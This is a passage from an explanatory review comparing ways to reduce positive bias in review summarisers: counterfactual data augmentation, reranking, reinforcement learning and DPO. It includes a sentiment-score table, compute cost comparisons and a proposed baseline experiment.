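If summarisers learn to be positive from mostly positive data, adding negative reviews should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large, Small or Both*, found that 83.5% of the reviews in an Amazon dataset and 72.3% in a Yelp dataset had more than three stars. They used ChatGPT to turn positive reviews into counterfactual ones, which give a negative opinion of the same product or restaurant with as few changes to the text as possible.

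Rewriting enough reviews to balance the data would have taken 360,000 to 630,000 outputs from ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 200,000 outputs to train a small model that represents sentiment and content separately, so it could combine the content of one review with the sentiment of another. A filter removed outputs with high perplexity and any that a classifier did not label negative.

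They tested two older summarisers, Copycat and Coop, on products whose reviews were either all five-star or all one-star. The table gives the average sentiment score of the Amazon summaries, where a summary with the right sentiment scores 100%, a neutral one 50% and a wrong one 0%.

| Summariser | Added data | Five-star products | One-star products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | None | 93.8% | 16.3% |
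| Copycat | ChatGPT only | 61.0% | 70.6% |
| Copycat | ChatGPT and small model | 61.1% | 76.8% |
| Coop | None | 82.8% | 58.0% |
| Coop | ChatGPT only | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| Coop | ChatGPT and small model | 90.8% | 84.9% |

ROUGE stayed roughly the same. Coop improved on both kinds of product, so it learned to follow its sources more closely. Copycat mostly became more negative, losing over 30 points on the products everyone liked, though it lost much less on Yelp.

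Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Opinions Are Not Always Positive*, that counterfactual data makes sentiment more consistent without reducing content quality. But a test on unanimous reviews can't show whether a model represents a 70–30 split correctly. Balanced data removes one cause of positive bias in a summariser, but it doesn't teach the summariser how much space to give a minority opinion. It is also harder to apply to a large language model, because most users can't change the model's original training data.

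### Paying once or paying every time

Reranking leaves the model unchanged, so developers can replace a bad scorer without retraining, but they must generate and score extra summaries on every use. For a product with 4,200 tokens of reviews, judging nine summaries on two qualities means processing the reviews 18 times, or about 76,000 tokens. A polarity classifier would take less compute because it would only need to score the reviews once.

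Reinforcement learning moves the extra sampling into training. If GRPO samples eight summaries for each of 10,000 sources, training uses 80,000 samples. Reranking from nine draws eight extra samples per product, so it matches that total after 10,000 products. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to update the model, so a small site might never summarise enough products to justify it. A large site would probably save money by training.

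DPO also requires extra computation only during training. Its preference pairs can come from reranking, as in Ri and colleagues' experiment, and the trained model then needs only one sample per source. A fixed set of pairs gives the model less opportunity to learn new ways to exploit the scorer's flaws than training in which the scorer rates fresh samples throughout. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly generate new pairs from the trained model, as Ri and colleagues did.

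### Has anyone compared these methods directly?

None of these studies compares the alternatives with a full three-reward system on the same data. Lei and colleagues also didn't ask the GPT models in their comparison for balance. The closest comparison comes from the policy-gradient baseline that Li and colleagues modelled on the 2024 method. It barely improved Llama 3.1's Equal Coverage and lowered its Coverage Parity only from 1.30 to 1.27.

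Unlike the original, that baseline had no imitation loss, because the datasets contain no human summaries, and it ran offline, learning from summaries collected in advance instead of sampling new ones as the policy changed. Li and colleagues report results only for Llama 3.1, because training was very unstable on Mistral and Gemma 2 even with a learning rate of one billionth. They judged the baseline by coverage, although the original method aims for proportion. The result shows that this version transferred badly to newer models, but not that FairPO would beat a well-tuned three-reward system.

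The gains in the separate studies can't settle the question either, because the researchers measured different things on different texts.

A useful first experiment would need no new training. Researchers could take the imitation-trained flan-T5 from the 2024 study, sample nine summaries for each of the same 200 products, and keep the one with the highest total under the same three rewards and weights. As a second baseline, they could put the true share of positive reviews into a current model's prompt. Human readers and a different polarity classifier would have to judge the results, since both reranking and reinforcement learning would have used the original one. If the best of nine matched the system trained with reinforcement learning, the main reason to prefer that training would be that it needs less computation per summary.
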